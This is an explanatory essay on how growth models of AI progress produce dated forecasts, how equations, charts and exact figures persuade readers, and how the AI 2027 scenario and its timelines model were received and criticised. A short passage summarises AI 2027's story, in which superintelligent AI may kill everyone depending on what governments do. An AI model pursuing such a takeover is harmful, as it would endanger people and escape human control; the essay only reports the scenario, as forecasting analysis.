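# How formal growth models of AI progress shape belief, and the risk of false precision

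## What a growth model of AI progress is and how it produces a date

A growth model of AI progress is a set of equations that describe how fast a quantity such as AI ability or research output grows, and what drives that growth. Forecasters use these models to put dates on milestones, such as the year in which AI could take over all the programming at an AI company, or the year in which it begins to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites both dates and explains the group's own, much more elaborate model. Like Moravec's, the newer models produce an exact answer whether or not anyone knows enough to justify one.

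### One claim in three forms

One claim is that by about 2029 AI will be able to do a software task that takes a skilled person a month.

A scenario is a written story of one possible future. For example, in the spring of 2029 an insurance company gives an AI agent the job of rebuilding its claims system. The engineers expect to have to rescue the project, but it doesn't need rescuing, and by the summer the company has stopped hiring. A reader can picture these events and argue about the consequences, but the story need not come with a probability, and its author may think it unlikely in this exact form.

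A judgement forecast has fewer steps. An expert considers what she knows and estimates, say, a 50% chance by the end of 2029. Anyone can later check that estimate against events, but nobody else can retrace how she reached it, and the wording of the question can change the answer a lot. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

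A formal model derives the date from stated numbers. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that o3, a leading OpenAI system of early 2025, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 110 minutes, and that the length of task AI systems could complete at that rate had doubled every 207 days since 2019. A working month is about 167 hours, which is six and a half doublings up from 110 minutes. If that trend continues from o3's release in April 2025, AI systems will succeed about half the time on month-long tasks by December 2028. A reader who doubts this date can say which figure she would change and calculate a new one.

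A growth model still relies on judgement, much of which goes into choosing the parameters, the numbers a modeller must supply before the model can run. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

### The simplest model, step by step

Suppose the best AI system today can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and suppose this length doubles every six months. Then the length after some time t is

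H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

where H0 is the starting value (one hour) and T is the doubling time (six months). After two and a half years there have been five doublings, so H = 1 × 2^5 = 32 hours.

That gives an ability for a chosen date. A forecaster usually wants a date for a chosen ability, so she picks a threshold H* and solves the same equation for t:

t = T × log2(H*/H0)

A threshold of 32 hours is 5 doublings away, which takes 30 months at 6 months per doubling. Every date from a model of this type comes from the quantity's current value, its doubling time and the threshold.

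The date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting value or the threshold. A true starting value of half an hour would delay the date by one doubling time, or six months, and so would raising the threshold from 32 to 64 hours. The doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so the date comes after 20 months at four months per doubling and after 40 months at eight, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues rely on the smaller effect of errors in the measured values when they argue that their trend would still matter if every measurement were off by a factor of ten. Such an error equals 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at their rate.

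### The main families of model

Trend extrapolation applies the formula almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, assembled 170 tasks in software and research, timed skilled people on most of them, and had AI systems attempt each task about eight times. For each system they then fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

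in which t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The chance is therefore 50% where t equals h, and that h is the system's time horizon. GPT-4's is 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data. The horizon measures the human length of a task, and does not show how long an AI can work unattended. Task results, human times and release dates go in. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons gives the doubling time, and the line's crossing of 167 hours gives a central date of mid-2029. (The sum above came out half a year earlier because it started from o3, which sits above the line.) The steeper trend of 2024 and 2025 alone would bring the date to around 2027. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026),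 a study of the software business, extends the same kind of line to a working year of 2,000 hours.

A second approach asks when somebody will be able to afford enough computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as a guide to how much it would take to train "transformative" AI, AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and her main formula multiplies three things:

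training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs while it takes in what a person takes in during one second. H, which is unrelated to METR's horizon, is the number of such seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the system helped. The last term is the number of such episodes that training needs, and it grows with P, the number of adjustable weights in the network. Cotra thought H could lie anywhere from one second to several years, so she split this approach into short, medium and long versions and gave them 20%, 30% and 15% of her belief. She gave another 10% to a version based on the size of the human genome, 5% to the computation in one human upbringing, 10% to the computation in all of animal evolution (about 10^41 FLOP), and 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. On the supply side, according to a summary by Epoch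 AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, she assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that spending grows up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model produced a probability for every year, reaching 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, and 90% only after 2100.

Cotra projected supply trends without including AI's own contribution to them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added that contribution to the model. He used "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it, to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude)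 as much effective compute as the first, which would take eight years at half an order of magnitude a year. Modelling human investment more carefully and adding bottlenecks raised the estimate to about 12 years. It then fell to about five when he included AI doing a growing share of the research on chips and software, which speeds up progress in both by an amount that depends on the returns to research. The model also gives a median date of 2043 for AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gives with the same assumptions about training requirements.

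Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a wider feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. One module converts investment into effective compute, another converts effective compute into the share of labour that is automated, and a third converts automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A user supplies figures such as the compute that full automation requires, the returns to research and the cost of expanding quickly. The software then finds the investment path that would benefit consumers most over time, and shows the resulting paths for output, consumption and automation. Epoch AI built GATE for exploring many scenarios, and lists simplifications such as leaving training data out of the equations. Even so, the AI Futures Project reports that GATE with its median parameters gives a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence.

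The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines METR's trend with a model of automated research. The modellers start from METR's graph and guess how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, a system able to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Projected progress slows if chips, money and staff grow more slowly than they have recently. It quickens as AI speeds up AI research, or if growth is superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last. After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can replace all human researchers, and then continues to superintelligence. The inputs are METR's horizons, projections of computing power and staff, and many parameters set by judgment. The outputs are a date for each milestone and the time between them. With parameters set to the median values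 of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, a superhuman coder (a milestone defined separately from the Automated Coder) arrives in December 2031.

### Medians, intervals and simulation

A single date doesn't show how unsure the modeller is about the parameters, so most modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws each parameter at random from a range the modeller has set, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and an 80% interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the results. Davidson's simulation gave a median of 2.9 years for going from 20% to full automation, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

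His median is lower than the five years of his best-guess run, partly because some combinations of parameters cannot occur together. If AI that can do everything turns out to be easy to train, the distance from 20% to 100% cannot be very large. Ruling out combinations that pair easy training with a very large distance lowers the median.

An interval's width reflects only the parameters the modeller allows to vary, so a parameter fixed at one value adds nothing to it, however doubtful that value is. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considered Cotra's model overconfident because it used single values for how fast computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

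Running the simulation also doesn't test its equations. In the toy model, which starts at one hour and has a threshold of 32 hours, suppose the forecaster knows only that the doubling time is between five and seven months, with all values equally likely. The median is then 30 months, and the 80% interval runs from 26 to 34 months. Using a million runs instead of ten thousand would only estimate those endpoints more precisely. But if every doubling after eight hours takes twice as long, the same range of doubling times gives an 80% interval of about 36 to 48 months, which does not overlap the first. The first interval therefore has an 80% chance of containing the date only if the simple equation is right. If the forecaster gives that equation a 70% chance and the slowdown a 30% chance, the probability that the date falls between 26 and 34 months is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

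Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times and obtained an 80% interval about two years wide for when AI will reach a one-month horizon. They add that the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and from whether their tasks resemble real work.

A forecast is accurate if it lies close to what happens, and precise if it is narrow or finely stated. If the event comes in 2036, a forecast of "March 2029" was precise but inaccurate, while "some time between 2028 and 2040" was accurate but imprecise. A tight cluster of simulated dates is evidence that a forecast is precise, but not that it is accurate.

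### False precision

False precision means stating a result more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. It can come from the inputs, the equations or the presentation, and each source needs a different remedy.

Inputs cause errors when somebody guesses or measures a number badly and then treats it as better known than it is. Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of that error to her estimate that algorithms improve by roughly 30% a year. A later estimate put the rate at 200%. Davidson's model had used figures similar to Cotra's. When the analyst John Crox replaced them with newer ones and left the equations unchanged, the model's date moved from 2043 to 2030.

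A growth model can have the wrong equations, and better data will not fix them. Doubt about whether the equations are right is called structural uncertainty, and two models from the AI Futures Project give an unusually clear measure of it. The group's April 2025 model, with median parameters, put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and its December 2025 model put it in December 2031. By the group's own breakdown, about two of those five years came from new parameter values and new projections of computing power and staff. The other three came from changes to the model's structure, chiefly a weaker effect of early automation on research (partly because a bug was fixed) and the inclusion of computing power for experiments. An uncertainty interval from the first model could not have accounted for errors in that model's own equations, however honestly the group had chosen its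 parameters.

The way a result is presented can add false precision or reduce it. The worked example gives "December 2028", but naming a month is too precise when starting from the fitted line instead of from o3 shifts the answer by half a year. Leaving out the range also adds false precision. Davidson's abstract gives only the median, "just 3 years", and only the results table shows that a tenth of the runs took more than 12. Cotra's model gave 2052, but she stated 2050, a round number that, as Epoch AI notes, avoids signalling too much precision. Karnofsky defended her method in the same spirit in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms of it that he had heard. Rounding did not correct the underlying estimate of algorithmic progress, though, and 2050 now looks about as wrong as 2052.

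## Why equations, graphs and exact figures persuade

Few people who read about a growth model will run it. Most decide how much to believe from a date, a graph and perhaps an equation. Psychologists have studied how these details affect readers, often by giving two groups the same text and adding an equation, a chart or a range to one group's copy. The effects are mostly small, and when other researchers repeated one of the best-known experiments, they did not find the effect.

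### Equations

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people in his new field admired mathematics too much to question it. One habit that bothered him was treating the properties of a model as properties of the real world. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested his suspicion on 200 American adults, recruited online, who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract was about sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation stood for nothing in either.

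The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. Half the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half in the other, so a general preference for one of the papers would cancel out. The effect was a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences between people, and it depended heavily on what they had studied. The 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social science rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher, and the 31 with degrees in other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 16 had medical degrees, too few to tell. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

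Eriksson guesses that people who cannot judge the mathematics defer to it out of respect. He did not test that explanation, and people who choose technical degrees may differ from others in more than their training. But he points to a similar result from 2008, when Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. The additions made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

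Eriksson's result suggests that an equation can raise a reader's opinion of a forecast without informing her, and that this happens mostly outside technical fields. An official with a law degree who reads the AI Futures Model would be in the susceptible group. A programmer may be harder to impress, but Eriksson tested only a meaningless equation. A growth model's equations do mean something, so the result doesn't discredit everyone who finds one convincing. An equation for how "research taste" speeds up AI progress is harder to judge, because its algebra can be correct even if its numbers are guesses.

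### Graphs

The evidence that graphs persuade just by looking scientific is much weaker. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink published an experiment in which 61 people read that a new medicine had cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some of them also saw a bar chart of those two numbers. Of the 31 who saw no chart, 10 said the medicine didn't really reduce illness, compared with 1 of the 29 who saw it. In a second experiment, 56 students read about a smaller reduction, and the chart again raised belief. A third experiment found the same effect for a chemical formula. Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart added no information and persuaded readers because readers associate charts with science.

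Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered a more ordinary explanation, that the bars had helped people see how large the effect was. They repeated the chart experiments four times, with 623 people in all, and added a question to test understanding. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the medicine, and to estimate how many would still catch it after taking the medicine. In the first replication the best answer was 11, since 20 × 47/87 is about 10.8.

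In that replication, 90% of people believed in the medicine without the chart and 87% with it, so the original effect did not appear. The chart did seem to help people understand the result, as their average error was about a third smaller. The other three replications used the smaller reduction, from 83% to 63%, and didn't clearly show that the chart improved understanding. The last one used Americans from the online platform that Tal and Wansink used for their first experiment, and people who saw the chart were less convinced than those who didn't. Dragicevic and Jansen combined all four and found that the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very likely reduced persuasion.

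Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why their results differed from the original, and FORRT's replication database entry, *Blinded with science*, lists no other attempt. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* noted in early 2018 that journals had retracted several of Wansink's papers but not this one. Later that year his employer, Cornell University, concluded that he had committed scientific misconduct, though he denied fraud. The failed replications alone are reason enough to set the chart result aside. Dragicevic and Jansen did not repeat the experiment with the chemical formula, so the only evidence for that result is the original paper. A related claim is that pictures of the brain make an article about neuroscience more convincing. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, one team's first attempt to repeat the experiment behind that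 claim, with 197 people, found no sign of an effect.

The graphs in AI forecasting usually contain far more than two bars. A reader who sees that the points on METR's graph fall near a straight line has learned something that would take a long paragraph to explain. If she then finds the forecast more believable, she may be responding to evidence. Dragicevic and Jansen argue that to show a chart biases people's judgement, researchers must first rule out that it helped people understand. They also cite an experiment by Pandey and colleagues in which charts persuaded people more than tables did, except for people who already disagreed with the message. Pandey's group could not tell whether the charts' information or their appearance made the difference.

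### Exact figures

Exact numbers seem to work differently, by making the person who gives them look more certain. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments in 2014. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that in the first, 187 undergraduates read numerical answers to ten questions and judged how confident each answerer had been. They thought someone who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 paid participants guessed prices in a game modelled on a television show. They saw round ($60) and exact ($63) suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them from then on. They preferred those who had given exact prices, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. Neither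 account gives the size of the preference, so it is hard to say how much an exact date would add to a forecast's appeal.

Treating a more precise number as more accurate makes sense when the number comes from a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people estimate quantities they are unsure of, estimates with more significant figures tend to be more accurate. Somebody who says 2,611 miles rather than "a couple of thousand" has probably looked it up.

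People usually round their answers when they know less, so an exact figure from a person can be a sign of knowledge. The same inference fails for a computer model, because the number of digits in its output depends on how someone wrote the program. The AI Futures Project's model would give a month and a year for the arrival of the superhuman coder even if every one of its parameters were a wild guess.

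People are also drawn to confidence. In experiments by Paul Price and Eric Stone (Wake Forest University, 2001), college students compared fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. The students preferred the more confident advisers, and thought they had been right more often even when they had not. Later research, which Gaertig and Simmons review in a paper discussed below, suggests that this preference holds mainly when people can't easily see how accurate the advisers have been. This is usually the case with forecasts of AI in the 2030s, because nobody will be able to check them for years.

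Exact figures may not always persuade better than round ones. Round numbers are easier to read and remember, and *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* concludes that existing research gives reasons to expect either kind to persuade better. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle, proposed by the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, that an estimate should be only as precise as the outcome allows, so someone who makes a point prediction about something incalculable will seem less credible. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that the appeal of confidence depends on the audience. Participants took a short test of whether they stop to question an answer that comes to mind quickly. Those who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign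 of incompetence, unless a forecaster could reasonably be sure in that situation.

### What it costs to state a range

The evidence suggests that a forecaster who wants people to listen gains nothing by leaving out the range. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When they had to choose between advisers, they more often chose one who gave uncertain advice over one who gave certain advice.

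Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, then measured whether people follow advice, since they may rate it highly without acting on it. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about ball games, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. One group saw only the best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points between them. The other group saw the same best guess with a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

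A range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's forecast. The effect went in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was often too small to be statistically significant. One study let people adjust their predictions instead of choosing, and the researchers calculated

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (model's prediction − first prediction)

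so that someone who moves from 40 points to 45 after seeing a forecast of 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. A range raised this weight by 0.03 to 0.04.

The study closest to AI forecasting asked 3,622 people to predict how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by August 2020, and showed them a real model's forecast with or without its 95% interval. Its result was in the same direction as those of most of the other studies. Gaertig and Simmons also cite Joslyn and LeClerc, who found that people trusted scientists' climate projections more when they included a 90% interval.

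Ranges can make people doubt the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on statements of fact. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes the result as a fall in confidence in the number without a loss of trust in its source. A careful forecaster should hope for this reaction, because her readers take the date less literally but keep listening to her.

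But the participants in the sports studies were not good at judging whether a range deserved their trust. Gaertig and Simmons gave some people sound forecasts and others forecasts with large random errors, and adding a range had a similar effect on both groups. In a study that compared 75% and 95% intervals, the width of the range made little difference either. The researchers based the width of their ranges for ball games on past results or bookmakers' odds. A growth model has no such record for the arrival of a superhuman coder, because nobody has seen one arrive yet. If people react to growth models as they did to these forecasts, they may trust a range that leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong as much as one that includes it.

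A record of past forecasts would be a better guide, and people do seem to use one. In a baseball study, participants who had seen how the model did on earlier games were 9 percentage points more likely to follow it. Part of this increase may have come from what the earlier games taught them about baseball, since they had no other information about how many hits a typical game produces.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

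Stories have an appeal of their own, and it comes from detail. Take the insurance company that gives an AI agent the job of rebuilding its claims system in the spring of 2029. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be capable of such a job by then. If it is, she gives a 60% chance that the company hands the job over that spring. If the company does, she gives a 50% chance that the agent needs no rescue, and if all that happens, a 30% chance that the company has stopped hiring by the summer. None of those steps looks far-fetched, but the probability of the whole story is

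0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045

or 4.5%. Adding another detail multiplies this by another number that cannot exceed one. In general, for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) ≤ P(A)

and so a longer story can never be more probable than a shorter version of itself.

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a single event in it. A reader asked only how likely a company is to stop hiring in the summer of 2029 might say 2%. After reading a full story that includes the hiring stop, she might give the story 10%. The two answers can't both be right, because the company stops hiring in every future where the story comes true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983.

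The error is easy to make because a reader given only the bare claim has to think of a reason why an insurer would stop hiring, and if she can't, the claim seems unlikely. The story gives her a reason. More detail makes the events seem to follow more naturally from one another, but it also adds to the number of things that must all happen.

If the story describes a route to a hiring freeze that she had never considered, she can sensibly raise her estimate of the freeze itself from 2% to 10%. Showing readers such routes is one of the better reasons to write scenarios. She would still be wrong to think the whole story more likely than the freeze alone.

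Exact figures make a forecaster look confident, just as details make a story feel real, but both make the forecast more likely to be wrong. In the toy model from the previous section, AI reaches 32-hour tasks between 25 and 35 months from now. The chance that it happens in any one month of that period is only 10%, or 7% once the forecaster allows for the possible slowdown. Unlike a story, which follows one path, a simulation can show the other possible dates, if whoever publishes the result includes them.

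None of the experiments described here presented the same AI forecast both as a growth model and as a written scenario. The claim that the model is more persuasive is an inference from studies of research abstracts, prices and ball games, which compared texts with and without a number or an equation, not numbers with stories. Which format has more influence may well depend on the reader, since Eriksson's technical and non-technical participants reacted so differently. The two can also appear together, as when the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* alongside its growth models. A reader may then trust the story more because of the work that went into the equations, although the equations do not model most of its events.

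### Good reasons to trust a model

Some of the trust people place in a formal model is reasonable. One way to test a reason for trusting a model is to ask whether it would also apply to Eriksson's nonsense equation. "It looks rigorous" and "the person who wrote this must know more mathematics than I do" would both apply, because neither depends on the equation's content.

A better reason is that a real model states its assumptions, so a critic such as Hobbhahn can point to the inputs that he thinks make it overconfident. An expert who only says "about 2050" may be relying on a doubtful belief about how fast algorithms improve without anyone, including her, noticing.

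Using a model also forces people to be consistent. Suppose someone believes that the best AI can do one-hour tasks, that this length doubles every six months, and that AI is ten years away from 32-hour tasks. Each belief sounds sensible alone, but 32 hours is five doublings away, and five doublings in ten years means one every two years. She must either give up the ten-year estimate or believe that progress is about to become four times slower. She may have a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or money. In conversation she might never have had to mention that reason, but once she states it, other people can examine it.

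Finally, other people can check the result. Crox could update Davidson's date by putting in newer figures, without arguing about the rest of the model. People can also find and correct mistakes in a published model, like the bug in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model. Most readers will never do this themselves, but they can reasonably trust a model more if they know that critics with the time and skill have examined it. The possibility of checking gives little reason for trust if nobody has done it, and checking the calculations shows only that the date follows from the assumptions. Someone who accepts a 50% chance by 2031 because the code runs correctly still has to ask where the inputs came from.

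## How models of AI progress reached the public

In March 2025 METR released its time-horizon chart, and in April the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which presented a written scenario alongside a growth model. Both reached far more people than technical forecasts usually do, and many readers took from them claims that the modellers had not made.

### The story and its supplements

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the text of *AI 2027*, which follows events month by month. In the story, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the whole economy within a year or two. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Five research supplements cover when AI will take over coding, how fast it will improve after that, how much computing power there will be, what goals AI systems will have, and how well companies will protect their systems from theft.

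The timelines forecast, the team's supplement on dates, comes with about 300 lines of simulation code. It estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. It contains two models. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The modellers preferred "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds time for the further skills the real job requires.

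Within a few weeks, the team reported almost a million visitors to the website, 166,000 views of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. A YouTube video about the scenario later got millions of views.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines forecast that was almost as long as the forecast. In it, titotal suggested that *AI 2027* spread, and that people treated it as a serious project, because it paired a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. This is a reasonable guess, since the experiments on equations and on detailed stories suggest that each can add to a text's appeal. But audience figures can't show whether the story would have spread as widely without the research. Alexander already had a large readership, and a claim that AI may kill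 everyone within a few years attracts attention even without code to support it.

When AI 2027 was published, the year in its title was no longer any author's median forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, has explained that 2027 was his median for artificial general intelligence when the team chose the date, based partly on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The fuller model and some new evidence then moved his median to 2028. The team considered setting the story a year later, but that would have meant a lot of rewriting and would hardly have changed the story's implications, so they noted the change in the website's first footnote instead.

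By then 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 22% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and the remaining 48% to later years or never. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2028, because the running total first passes 50% that year. She also gives a 78% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. Kokotajlo says he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference between the mode and the median. But someone who knows only the title will naturally assume that the team expects it to happen in 2027.

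### A curve the model had not produced

A note on the *AI 2027* website explained why the team forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027. It included a graph of METR's data with a steep curve drawn through the points and extended into the future. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared later versions of this graph when new AI systems came out. Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction". Kokotajlo wrote that a new result was consistent with the group's prediction of superexponential growth, but that it was much too early to tell.

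titotal tried to work out which version of the model had produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The supplement had separate forecasts by Lifland and by another modeller, Nikola Jurkovic, and the graph named neither. One version showed the tasks that AI completes half the time, although the model only deals with an 80% success rate. The team had also adjusted the curve when it added data points, which the simulation never does.

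Lifland confirmed that the simulation had not produced the curve, which he said was "meant to give a rough sense" of the model. He then compared the curve with simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that it did not represent them well.

The labelling error mattered because people were using the curve to judge the forecast. If a model produces a curve and the next AI system lands on it, that is a little evidence for the model. If somebody draws the curve only to give a rough sense of the model, a new point on it tells us very little about the model, and if they redraw the curve as points arrive, it will fit almost any result. Kokotajlo and Alexander did say that the new results were only weak evidence, but the curve those results supported was not part of the forecast.

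### A benchmark fit that did not feed the simulation

The first step in the benchmarks-and-gaps model is to estimate when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, which the modellers took to be the level of the best human. The supplement shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with a ceiling of 2.0 that the modellers chose themselves. They used this curve to obtain an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching 1.5.

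titotal searched the code for this calculation and found nothing that used the RE-Bench data. The simulation draws the date from a range that each forecaster typed in. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The fitted curve could have given a completely different answer and the simulated dates would have stayed the same, unless the forecasters had changed their ranges by hand.

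titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the forecasters' ranges in one of the supplement's tables, but still thought the text implied that the curve fed the simulation. Lifland's answer was that the fit had informed the ranges, and that a forecaster should be free to adjust a fitted value when she knows something the data don't show. He has a point. The fit depended on a guessed ceiling, and his own range, which was several times wider, was probably the more honest of the two. But a reader who sees a curve through data will trust the input more than one who reads "September 2025 to January 2031, in my judgement".

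Lifland agreed that the team should have explained the adjustment more clearly and that it might have been better to leave RE-Bench out. RE-Bench was partly left over from a version of the model that the team had built before METR published its time-horizon paper.

### "Informed by" and "derived from"

On the website's front page, the team calls the scenario its "best guess", informed by trend extrapolations and war games, among other things. In the online discussion of titotal's critique, one reader complained that the publicity had gone further and suggested that the team had derived its forecasts from the research. Another reported talking to people outside AI research, most of whom were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story.

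Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this surprise came from misunderstanding how people forecast anything so complicated. He compared the timelines model to a rough calculation that a blogger does in the middle of a post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo replied that the comparison was closer to the truth than saying the models had played no meaningful part, but that it understated their importance.

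The team wrote the story and the supplements in parallel over many months, and by Kokotajlo's account each supplement affected the story differently. The story used the computing power figures directly. An early draft of the supplement on goals determined the AIs' ultimate goals in the story. The work on how fast AI would improve helped the team choose the milestones and decide how much AI speeds up research at each one. The timelines model served mostly as a check. The team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, but it didn't, so they kept the date.

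"Informed by" was therefore accurate, but it covered everything from copying a number to glancing at a result. The public discussed the date more than any other part, and the final model had mainly been a check on that date.

Reviewing could cause a similar confusion, because most people who see a simulation and hear about hundreds of reviewers will assume that some of them checked the simulation. The team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, although some had seen only parts of it. One of the modellers later said that the team had also sent the timelines supplement to reviewers of the later drafts, but that almost none seemed to have looked at it. The team asked the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate parameters, but did not specifically ask it to examine the equations. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found.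 The same modeller estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and was surprised that the best critics spent so much of their time on the model.

### Lifland's reply and the missing disclaimer

Lifland replied to titotal on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, for which the team paid a $500 bounty. He also apologised for the graph, saying the team "should have prioritized making it more precisely faithful to the model" and would do so in future.

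He did not accept titotal's main conclusion. He thought the objections, including the mathematical ones to the shape of the curve, were not strong enough to rule out superhuman coders by 2027 as a serious possibility. More data would be welcome, he wrote, but nobody could yet test every part of a model that included all the important factors, and he still considered this the least bad model available. At first he wrote that the critique would not move the team's overall median much, but he later edited this to say that the changes it prompted might well do so. In his updated version of the two models, the medians were already 2029 and 2030, but the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still about 25–40% in both.

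Lifland thought the front page had been careful, since it called the task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. He also stood by Kokotajlo's description of the scenario as "deeply researched". But he conceded that Alexander and others had sometimes pointed to the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and that people could misinterpret this.

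He conceded more about the timelines supplement, which never said prominently that it relied on many debatable parameter choices as well as on trends in data. He had been frustrated when earlier forecasts didn't make this clear, so he admitted that he was "plausibly" being hypocritical. He had not considered a disclaimer before publication, perhaps because he thought it was obvious that forecasting AI requires estimating some parameters by intuition. He now hesitated to add one because readers outside the "rationalist" community, the online circle where much of this debate takes place, might conclude that the forecast was useless, when he thought it was quite informative. He said that this might be motivated reasoning.

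The reader who had complained about the publicity saw the difficulty, but said that leaving out the disclaimer was also risky, because a critique like titotal's could do more damage if it became widely known than a plain statement at the start.

Gaertig and Simmons found that people rate an adviser lower for being "not sure", but not for giving a range. This offers some support to both positions. A blunt warning that the parameters were guesses might have had the effect Lifland feared, but he could probably have shown the uncertainty in numbers with little downside.

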